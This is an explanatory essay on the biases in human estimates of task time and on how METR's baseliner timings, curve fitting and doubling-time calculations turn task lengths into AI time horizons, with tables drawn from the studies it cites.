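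Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment by Roy and Christenfeld in which people folded one, three or nine paper rabbits, without being told their times, and then predicted how long three more would take. People who had folded one rabbit overestimated the time, while those who had folded three underestimated it and those who had folded nine underestimated it by more. Pianists in another study showed the same pattern when they predicted how long pieces would take to play. Their predictions were 48% too high for recently learned pieces, 11% too high for well-learned pieces and 19% too low for pieces they knew extremely well. With practice, many small steps merge into a few larger ones, which may make the task seem shorter.

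In both experiments, predictions became more optimistic with experience, but also more accurate. In software projects, people with more relevant experience tend to give higher and more realistic estimates because they can identify more of the work a project will need. General experience helps very little. An annotator who has fixed many similar bugs is therefore a better choice than one who has fixed none. Faulty memory probably affects annotators' estimates too, since they have to rely on remembered durations no matter who will do the work.

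### Short tasks and long tasks

People tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, or at least to underestimate them by more. Their judgements drift towards the middle of the range they have in mind, so what counts as long depends on the other items in the set. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for as long as it had been visible. In the first week, the circle stayed for between 494 and 847 milliseconds, and people held the key too briefly for the longest interval. In the second week, the range was 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and they held the key too long for the same 847-millisecond interval.

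Much of the evidence from real projects that people underestimate large tasks more than small ones is weaker than it looks. Suppose several people do the same task, each with an estimate of 100 hours. Some have bad luck and take 130 hours, and others take 80. An analyst who sorts these jobs by actual time will find that the "large" ones ran over and the "small" ones came in under, although they were all the same job. Sorting by estimated time creates the opposite pattern, because the jobs with the lowest estimates include some that were underestimated by chance. In a comparison of 13 studies, all seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that people underestimated large tasks more. The studies that measured size by the estimate found little or no bias of this kind. Experiments in which the researcher fixes the size avoid this problem and still find the bias, but only for small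 tasks, such as counting sheets of paper.

Estimates of many kinds of quantity drift towards the middle, so annotators' time estimates probably do too. In a set where most fixes take under an hour, annotators would tend to rate a six-hour fix too low and a very short fix too high. Three of the four fixes that METR timed took longer than the 15 minutes annotators had allowed. This seems to contradict the second tendency, but the four tasks came from the lowest band, and picking tasks by a low estimate makes underestimates more likely.

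When an expert knows little about a particular task, an estimate close to the usual time for such tasks will be more accurate on average than an extreme one. But estimates that cluster around the usual time make short and long tasks look more alike than they are, which is a problem when an analyst needs the spread of task lengths.

### Numbers and wording that move an estimate

The anchoring effect occurs when a number seen beforehand influences a later estimate. In one of Jørgensen's experiments, software professionals estimated the same task, some after reading the customer's expected figure and being told to ignore it. Those who saw no figure gave a median estimate of 160 hours.

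| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| None | 160 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

The absurd figure of 4 hours lowered the estimates more than the less implausible 40 hours did. One possible explanation is that a low number brings easy solutions to mind. Another is that people start from the number and stop adjusting as soon as they reach something plausible. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a somewhat weaker effect when real software companies were paid to give second opinions on a project. The largest shift came from a statement that the work should be finished within three weeks, which lowered the estimates even though a rushed project would normally need more hours.

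This effect doesn't depend on who will do the work, so it should apply to annotators. Their previous answer may also affect their next one. Professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave 95. Annotators often work through long lists, and if they all see the tasks in the same order, they will share the resulting errors. Giving each annotator a different random order would make much of the error average out.

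The form of the question can also affect the estimate. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik gave 54 employees of a web-development company the same specification. One group estimated the total effort, with a median of 220 hours. The other group first said how many of the requirements the company could complete in about 30 hours and then estimated the remaining work, which gave a median total of 85 hours. Nobody built the system, so the true figure is unknown, but 46 companies that had estimated nearly the same work for ordinary pay gave a median of 190 hours. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other professionals, the medians were 200 and 120 hours, a difference that could easily have been chance. They suspect the 30 hours acted as an anchor. Until there is stronger evidence, it seems safer to ask how long one bug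 fix takes than how many an engineer could complete in a day.

The unit of an estimate can have a similar influence. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked 74 software professionals to estimate two tasks in either work hours or workdays, then converted the workdays to hours using the length of each person's own working day. For the smaller task, those answering in days predicted 88 hours and those answering in hours predicted 45. For the larger task, the figures were 335 and 224. Asking for an estimate in days suggests that the task is big. Annotators who choose between time bands get a similar hint, because a top band of "over 4 hours" implies that four hours is a long time for this kind of work.

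Irrelevant text raised estimates in a laboratory experiment. Developers estimated 66 hours for a small camera application, and 90 hours when the description also included a long account of the dating company that wanted it. In a field experiment with software companies, however, a much longer specification made almost no difference. Bug reports vary greatly in length, so researchers could check whether report length correlates more strongly with annotators' estimates than with measured times.

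### METR's trial of experienced developers

People can misjudge how long a task took even just after finishing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

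| Judgement or measurement | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is far from what anyone predicted. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected 76 minutes with AI, but the measured effect implies 119. The outside experts expected about 61 minutes, roughly half the measured figure, even though they had no stake in finishing the tasks.

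The trial is better evidence of how well developers estimate the difference AI makes to task time than of how well they estimate task time itself. To judge that difference, a developer has to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise, which nobody observes. A developer could be good at estimating task time and bad at estimating AI's effect on it. Still, these developers had done many tasks with and without AI, on code they knew very well, and the experience barely changed their minds. Perhaps working with an AI assistant felt easier and they mistook ease for speed. Staff reports of how much time AI saves therefore need some measurement to support them.

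METR began a larger experiment later in 2025 and described its early results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR does not consider these figures reliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks are probably ones where AI helps a lot, so the true saving is probably larger than estimated.

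The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026. The follow-up shows how beliefs about time can interfere with measuring it, because people who are convinced that a tool saves time become reluctant to work without it, and the comparison requires them to. It doesn't show that the developers in the first trial were right about their own work, since they were judging older tools.

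### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most common advice is probably to break a task into parts. In the mildest version, the estimator only lists the parts before estimating the whole. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people predicted that formatting a document would take 8.5 minutes, or about 13 minutes if the researchers first reminded them of details such as italics and special characters. They also report that estimates for software projects were 10% too low on average when planners used checklists and 38% too low when they didn't. Better-run projects may be more likely to use checklists, so the checklists may not explain the whole difference.

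The fuller method is to estimate each part separately and add up the results. This raises the total, partly because people are less prone to underestimate small tasks, so it can correct an underestimate but make an overestimate worse. In an experiment with office tasks that people tended to overestimate, predictions for the whole were 2% and 5% too high, and predictions by parts were 9% and 10% too high. In a second experiment, where people tended to underestimate, predictions for the whole were 13% and 26% too low, and predictions by parts were 0% and 8% too low. In a study of software tasks, estimates by parts were higher but less accurate. An annotator who forgets a part will leave its time out of the sum, as the developers in the 2,400-hour project may have done.

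Comparison with past cases follows more directly from Kahneman and Tversky's diagnosis. They proposed that the expert pick a class of similar cases, find how outcomes in that class are distributed, and then move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, moving it further if such intuitions predict poorly. They admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Buehler and colleagues later tested a simpler version on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. One group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. Another group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

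| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, ignoring direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled it and linked it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

The students remembered finishing late in the past and still predicted an early date. Linking these memories to the current task removed the bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate; they were now too early as often as too late. This would help someone who averages estimates over hundreds of benchmark tasks, but not someone who needs the length of one task. The experiment is only indirect evidence about annotators, because the students were predicting their own finishing dates.

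Past cases can mislead if they are unusual. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a government organisation that based its estimate for a new software project on a similar one that had gone very well. The earlier team had been exceptionally skilled, and the new project overran badly. Comparisons can also produce contradictory answers. When professionals estimated one project as a percentage of another, one group put project A at 78% of project B on average, and the other put project B at 70% of project A. Estimating the difference in hours gave more sensible results. People also tend to see tasks as more alike than they are, so a reference task should be roughly the same size as the new one.

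A formula fitted to past projects could replace the expert's judgement, but it would not necessarily be more accurate. Jørgensen found fifteen studies that compared experts with formal models of software effort. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. The experts did better in all four experiments where the model had not been fitted to the organisation's own data, which is a reason not to use a formula fitted to one set of tasks on a different set.

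Feedback has improved estimates less than expected. In independent studies, the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which developers record their estimates and actual times and analyse the differences, did not improve accuracy. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also report a trial of lessons-learned sessions, in which twenty software professionals estimated and then completed the same five tasks. After each task, half of them spent about 30 minutes working out why their estimate had been right or wrong. On the later tasks, the median error was about 50% of the actual time in both groups. Both groups improved as they got to know the code, so without a control group the sessions would have appeared to work.

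Training people to recognise biases may help, although the evidence is limited, and warnings about anchors have consistently failed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that the only safe protection against an anchor is not to see it. They also found that a developer's past optimism was the best available predictor of future optimism, though not a very good one. Choosing annotators by their past estimates may therefore achieve more than retraining existing ones.

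## Timing people on the task instead of asking

One way to avoid an estimator's errors is to pay people to do the task and time them. METR does this for most of the tasks it uses to calculate its time horizons, and calls these people baseliners. The recorded times still depend on a good deal of judgement about whom to hire, what to reward them for, and what to do with failed attempts.

### How METR times people

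Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks and timed people differently on each. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from 1 minute to 30 hours. METR hired professionals in the relevant field for these tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems, while METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. METR paid for up to eight hours on a task, and offered bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the other professionals. A task's length was the geometric mean of the times of those who reached its target score.

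This set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds to every recorded time. That delay would be large compared with the time taken by the tasks in the second set, which are 66 single steps such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR employees did these on a purpose-built web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

The third set, RE-Bench, has seven research-engineering tasks. METR gave baseliners a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. It recorded the length of each task as eight hours, and an AI system passes if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than unaided people would have set.

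In total, METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the HCAST tasks, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded. Across all three sets, 148 of 169 tasks had human baselines, and researchers estimated the length of the other 21, all from HCAST.

That is roughly four successful attempts for each timed HCAST task, which doesn't pin down a task's length very well. If people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the spread ErnestScribbler used, an average of four is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and a single success is uncertain by the full 2.3. These errors partly cancel over a large set of tasks, but there are few tasks at any particular length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best AI systems' horizons lay for most of 2025. One of METR's authors replied in the comments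 that the small number and narrow range of tasks was one of their own main reasons not to read too much into the results.

Completion times also reflect things other than the difficulty of the work. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Suppose two tasks each need 5 minutes of reading, but one needs 3 minutes of actual work and the other needs 9. Their recorded times are 8 and 14 minutes, so the second task has three times the work but takes less than twice as long. Reading time also varies between tasks for reasons that probably matter little to an AI system. This may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though this explanation is only a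 guess.

### Counting only the successes

METR's task lengths leave out everyone who failed, which tends to make them too short. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after one hour and two hours, and the other two give up after three hours and four. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 85 minutes. But the two who gave up would have needed more than three and four hours, so the geometric mean for all four people is more than 132 minutes.

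Survival analysis is a standard way to use such attempts. Medical researchers developed it for patients who leave a trial before the outcome is known. It treats a failure after three hours as evidence only that the task would take that person longer than three hours. Someone who quits after ten minutes therefore has almost no effect on the estimated task length, which seems right. The usual form assumes that people who stop would have needed about as much more time as those who continue. If people tend to stop when they see they are making no progress, the estimate will still be too short.

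METR didn't do this for two reasons. It would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. It also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system. Some lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme encouraged this, because a struggling baseliner could often earn more by guessing quickly, or giving up, and moving on to another task.

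One of the paper's main authors later confirmed, in a post on the limits of METR's method, that counting failures as "longer than X hours" would increase the task lengths. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis puts a size on the effect. Including failed human attempts raised the AI systems' time horizons by between 28% and 47%, so a horizon of 60 minutes would become 77 to 88 minutes. (The choice of average matters nearly as much. According to the same METR author, ordinary means would have been about 25% higher than geometric ones.)

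Whether to count the failures depends on what the task length is for. Someone who wants to know how long a competent person takes can reasonably ignore people who lacked the skills. Ignoring failures is harder to justify when comparing people with AI systems, because every failure by an AI system counts against it. If a task is ambiguous and requires a lucky guess, only the people who guess right count towards its length. Their times are short, so an AI system that guesses wrong fails a task that looks easy. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think it is worst for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. They expect those lengths to be underestimates, which would mean that AI systems are somewhat more capable than their horizons suggest.

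### The baseliners' own time horizon

If failures count in full for people too, METR's method gives them a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to try for about eight.

Taken literally, this means that AI systems overtook METR's contractors during 2025. On the original task set, METR (2026) lists horizons of 94 minutes for o3, 138 for GPT-5 and 289 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some critics accept this reading more or less literally. They argue that a fixed 50% success rate is arbitrary, and that METR's own baseliners fell short of it on long tasks. They would rather measure the task length up to which an AI system is more reliable than the people who tried the same tasks.

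METR thinks the incentives made the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. Kwa and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. When they reviewed attempts, they saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability. They say a substantial fraction of the failures had irrelevant causes, but they don't give a number, and the size of the correction depends on it.

I find METR's explanation plausible, but it casts some doubt on the task lengths. If incentives led people to abandon tasks they could have finished, their failures are poor evidence about human ability, but the people who stayed were probably those for whom the work was going well, and their times will be shorter than a typical professional's. The critics' alternative has the same problem. It uses the point where two falling success curves cross, one for people and one for an AI system. When the curves are nearly parallel, a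 small change in how well people did on the longest tasks can move that point from minutes to days.

Changing how people are paid would help settle this. METR could pay them for their time whether or not they succeed, so that payment no longer gives them a reason to leave for an easier task. RE-Bench comes close because everyone works for a fixed eight hours, but the fixed time also means it doesn't measure how long the work takes.

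### People who know the code

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in the internal test, but the test involved very few tasks. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories, split one issue in two, and compared the maintainers' times with those of outside contractors. Maintainers scored each solution as if reviewing it for use, from 0 (wrong and needing a complete rethink) to 1 (ready to use as it was).

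| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The other two issues, which took maintainers 20 minutes and 235 minutes, have no contractor times, so the range of 5 to 18 rests on four comparisons. Its lower end is probably too low, because the contractor on issue 8 scored only 0.25 and would have needed more time to produce something usable. Three of the four issues took the maintainers five minutes, and a newcomer has to learn what the code does before making even a five-minute change. On a week-long project that learning would take up a smaller share of the time, so the ratio might be much lower, and multiplying a maintainer's estimate by 16 could greatly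 overstate how long a newcomer would take.

Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The systems did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. Issue 11 shows the difference most clearly. It asked for simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes, and none of the AI systems completed it in about 30 attempts. That would be surprising for a five-minute task, but it is about what one would expect from AI systems of that generation on a task that takes a person an hour and a half.

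This is a reason to use the times of people who are new to the code, but the agreement could be partly luck, because the contractors and the AI systems struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools or techniques, while the AI systems knew these well but had trouble with the wider context of a real project. If AI systems get better at using context, their results may stop matching newcomers' times.

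Familiarity with the project also affected how reliably people judged the solutions. Different maintainers' scores for the same work had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.91. For contractors the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6, although they spent more than twice as long on each solution. When no program can score the work, an evaluator therefore needs people who know the project to judge the results, even if newcomers are the ones timed on the task.

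METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. It adds that a professional who already had the context would probably finish sooner. But Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are likely much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times, although engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster still. METR tries to limit the effect of context by choosing tasks that need little of it. Most jobs do need it, so an AI system with a two-hour horizon may still fail at work that takes an established employee ten minutes.

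### Where timing gives out

METR doubled the number of long tasks in its January 2026 update, but it timed almost none of them.

| | Original task set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured times | 6 | 5 |
| Share of all tasks with an estimated length | 12% | 29% |

The last figure, which amounts to about 66 tasks, comes from Nguyen and Fithian. They explain that METR used an expert's value where it had no human times or considered them invalid, for instance because too few people had succeeded. If 26 of those tasks are the long ones without measured times, the other 40 make up about a fifth of the tasks under eight hours. So most short and medium tasks have measured lengths, but 84% of the long ones don't. METR may have measured fewer than five of the long tasks, since the lengths of the RE-Bench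 tasks are time limits and METR doesn't say whether they are among the five.

An estimated length is usually better informed than a guess. Someone had completed every task in the original set at least once, to prove that it was possible. Often this was a member of METR's staff or a tester working under looser conditions, so METR left the attempt out of the measured times. Researchers based their estimates on how long these test runs had taken and on the measured times of similar tasks, which is close to placing a new task among tasks with recorded times. But a staff member who knows how the task was built may be much faster than a contractor, and the measured tasks available for comparison are mostly shorter. METR also revised the human time for 26 existing tasks in its 2026 update.

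Few tasks have both an estimate and a measured time, so there is little evidence of how far off the estimates are. In METR's small check of the SWE-bench labels, several of the shortest fixes took much longer than labelled, while two fixes labelled as one to four hours both took between two and three. That is mildly encouraging for longer tasks, but two fixes of that length are very weak evidence about a 20-hour task, and different people made the estimates for the longer tasks.

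A consistent error in the human times for long tasks would have little effect on the long-run trend. In Kwa and colleagues' results, the time horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is almost 12 doublings. If better human times doubled the latest horizon, that would add one more doubling over the same period and make the doubling time about 8% shorter. The same correction matters much more over a shorter period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. Adding one more would increase the apparent rate of progress by about 40%. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the concern that systematic errors in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, and his colleague repeats it in the post on the method's limits.

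The main obstacle to timing long tasks is cost. Suppose METR wanted two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take a working week, and half of all attempts succeeded. It would need 200 attempts and, if failures took as long as successes, 8,000 hours of skilled work, more than three times the hours spent on the whole 2025 study. At $143.61 an hour, the engineer's wage that Kwa and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, this would cost about $1.15 million. METR couldn't save money by having the same person repeat a task, because they would already know the solution. People willing to work without AI may also be harder to find now, since many developers in METR's productivity experiment no longer wanted to do so.

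### Times recorded for other purposes

Other benchmarks avoid the cost of hiring baseliners by using times that already exist, or by asking the people who did the work. Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises from past competitions, uses first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve each exercise. These are real times from teams that had a strong reason to hurry.

The fastest time depends on how many teams enter. If teams varied as much as people do by ErnestScribbler's figure, and their times followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of ten teams would typically be about 3.6 times as fast as the middle one, and the fastest of a hundred about 8 times as fast. The same exercise would therefore look less than half as long in a large competition as in a small one. Several people may also have worked on the exercise together, and a team may have spent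 part of the time on other exercises. First-solve times are probably more useful for ranking exercises within one competition than for estimating how many hours a professional would need.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, relies on times reported by the people who wrote the tasks. They draw on their own jobs, so they know the context that METR's contractors lack. GDPval's times are therefore closer to how long a maintainer would take than to how long a contractor would, and the two benchmarks may assign very different lengths to similar work. The task writers also have to remember or judge how long the work took, so their times may contain the same memory errors as other estimates.

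The Remote Labor Index uses the hours freelancers recorded for their projects. Long projects are affordable to include because a client has already paid for the work. But each project has only one freelancer's hours, with no second attempt to average with them, and freelancers tend to take jobs that suit them. The data also cover only successfully finished projects, so, like METR's, they omit people who tried similar work and gave up. Freelancers who bill by the hour may also take longer, since they have less reason to hurry than those on a fixed price.

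When no one has recorded how long a job took, its price might serve as a substitute, since longer work should generally cost more. SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, consists of about 1,400 freelance programming tasks with known payments. According to the METR author's post, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and an AI system's success rate on it, and the author doesn't know why. The prices may be a poor measure of how long the tasks take, or AI success may depend little on task length in this kind of work. Someone would have to time people on the tasks to find out which.

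## From task times and AI success rates to a time horizon

Once every task has a length, METR fits a curve to each AI system's passes and failures to get that system's time horizon. It then fits a line through the horizons of successive systems to get the doubling time. Errors in the human times can carry through both steps. Some have no effect on the doubling time, while others can change it by a factor of two.

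### The success curve

Kwa and colleagues assume that an AI system's chance of completing a task depends on how the task's length compares with the system's horizon:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task length, h is the AI system's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when x is zero, so an AI system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon.

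With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings from the task time to the horizon. Suppose an AI system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or 23%. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings below 60 minutes, which is about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real AI systems, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

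METR runs each AI system several times on every task, then picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that are variants of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes. A family of 16 variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so results on very easy tasks affect the horizon for very hard ones. In the METR research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alex Barry altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then fitted the curve again. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

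This happens because the real AI system sometimes fails tasks on which the curve predicts a success rate close to 100%. A failure is a hundred times less probable at a predicted success rate of 99.9% than at 90%, so a few such failures have a large effect on the fit. They make the best-fitting curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

### The March 2026 correction and other curves

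A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had also made the curves too flat. METR's software had penalised steep slopes. Such penalties, called regularization, are a common way to stop a fit from following chance patterns in the data, but this one was large enough to distort the horizons.

The distortion was worst for the strongest AI systems, because the task set contains few tasks that they fail. Suppose an AI system passes 80% of 2-hour tasks and there are hardly any results for longer ones. The curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours if its slope is 0.6, but at about 14 hours if its slope is 0.5. Barry reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. For weak AI systems, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the penalty had tended to make their horizons too short. The January 2026 figures, including the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate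 the correction.

After finding one mistake, Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others made no assumption about the curve's shape. Across the reasonable methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon. Barry also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The method that predicted best gave all AI systems the same slope, which puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's usual method, on 11 of 12 measures. They then improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time.

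A few tasks can affect the time horizon as much as the choice of curve. When Barry left out METR's published tasks, most 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about 7 hours. Nearly all of the drop came from the research-engineering tasks of RE-Bench, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 completed every time and Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and Barry thinks Claude Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of work. All of these alternative estimates fall within the published confidence interval, which is very wide.

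### Tasks of the same length

The formula gives every one-hour task the same chance of success, but the actual chance varies greatly from task to task. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon on the original task set. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that running the AI system twice on a task will usually produce one success.

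In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for AI. One standard deviation in difficulty corresponds to a factor of about 4.7 in human time. A 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is about as hard for AI systems as a typical 47-minute task.

With so much variation, an "80% horizon" can mean two things. What Moss calls the typical horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the system passes 80% of all tasks of that length, including hard ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes. At 50%, the two horizons are equal.

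Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the useful one for someone about to hand an AI system a random task, which seems right. But the figure of 0.8 minutes is probably too low. In the discussion under Moss's post, METR researchers replied that their own method is already closer to the marginal definition, because they fit the curve to the easy and hard tasks of each length together. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the difference comes from the tasks whose lengths researchers had estimated. If a researcher estimates that a 3-hour task takes 30 minutes, it will look like an unusually hard 30-minute task. Moss's method would count that error as variation in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon.

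### Doubling times

To find the doubling time, METR plots the horizons of AI systems on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line through the systems that were the best available at their release. If the line rises from 10 to 80 minutes over 600 days, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is 200 days.

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a confidence interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizons gave almost the same figure, 204 days. In January 2026, METR published new doubling times for its original and its enlarged task sets:

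| AI systems released | Original task set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the earliest AI systems, so the top right figure reuses their old horizons. Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

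The March correction should make the shortest of these doubling times a little longer. A 20% cut in the newest horizon removes about a third of a doubling. If the horizon had doubled six times over the period, the doubling time would grow by about 6%, from 89 to 94 days.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is longer than the 89 days from January, but this is poor evidence of a slowdown because METR has changed the tasks since then and the two figures may cover different periods. METR had warned in May that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on the previous task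 set, so a horizon of a working week depends on the new, longer tasks, whose human times are largely estimates.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every AI system's horizon will be too long, and the line through them will be too high but about as steep, so the doubling time will change little. Some kinds of error in the human times also have little effect on the doubling time, but others would change it.

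### Errors that shift or stretch the scale

Human times that are all wrong by the same factor don't change the doubling time. If every recorded time is k times the true time, log t in the formula rises by log k for every task, and raising log h by log k gives the same predicted probabilities. Every horizon is then k times too long, so the ratios between horizons stay the same.

Even a forecast of when AI systems will reach a given horizon is not very sensitive to this error. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If all horizons were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If instead the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

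Errors that grow or shrink with task length do affect the doubling time. Suppose the estimates follow this rule:

log estimate = a + b × log true time

With b above 1, the estimates exaggerate the differences between short and long tasks. With b below 1, they make tasks look more alike. Solving the rule for the true time and putting the result into the success formula gives

success probability = σ((β/b)(a + b log h − log estimate))

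This has the same form as before, with a slope of β/b and a log horizon of a + b log h. Each time the true horizon doubles, the fitted horizon grows by b doublings, so the fitted doubling time is the true doubling time divided by b.

For example, annotators' estimates tend to drift towards the middle of the range they have in mind, which would make b less than 1. If b were 0.8, a task 16 times as long as another would be estimated to be only about 9 times as long. Progress would then look slower than it was, because a true doubling time of 200 days would be measured as 250.

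### The time labels on SWE-bench Verified

This effect can be large. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' time bands as task lengths, they found a doubling time of about 70 days for AI systems released in 2024, compared with 143 days on their own tasks.

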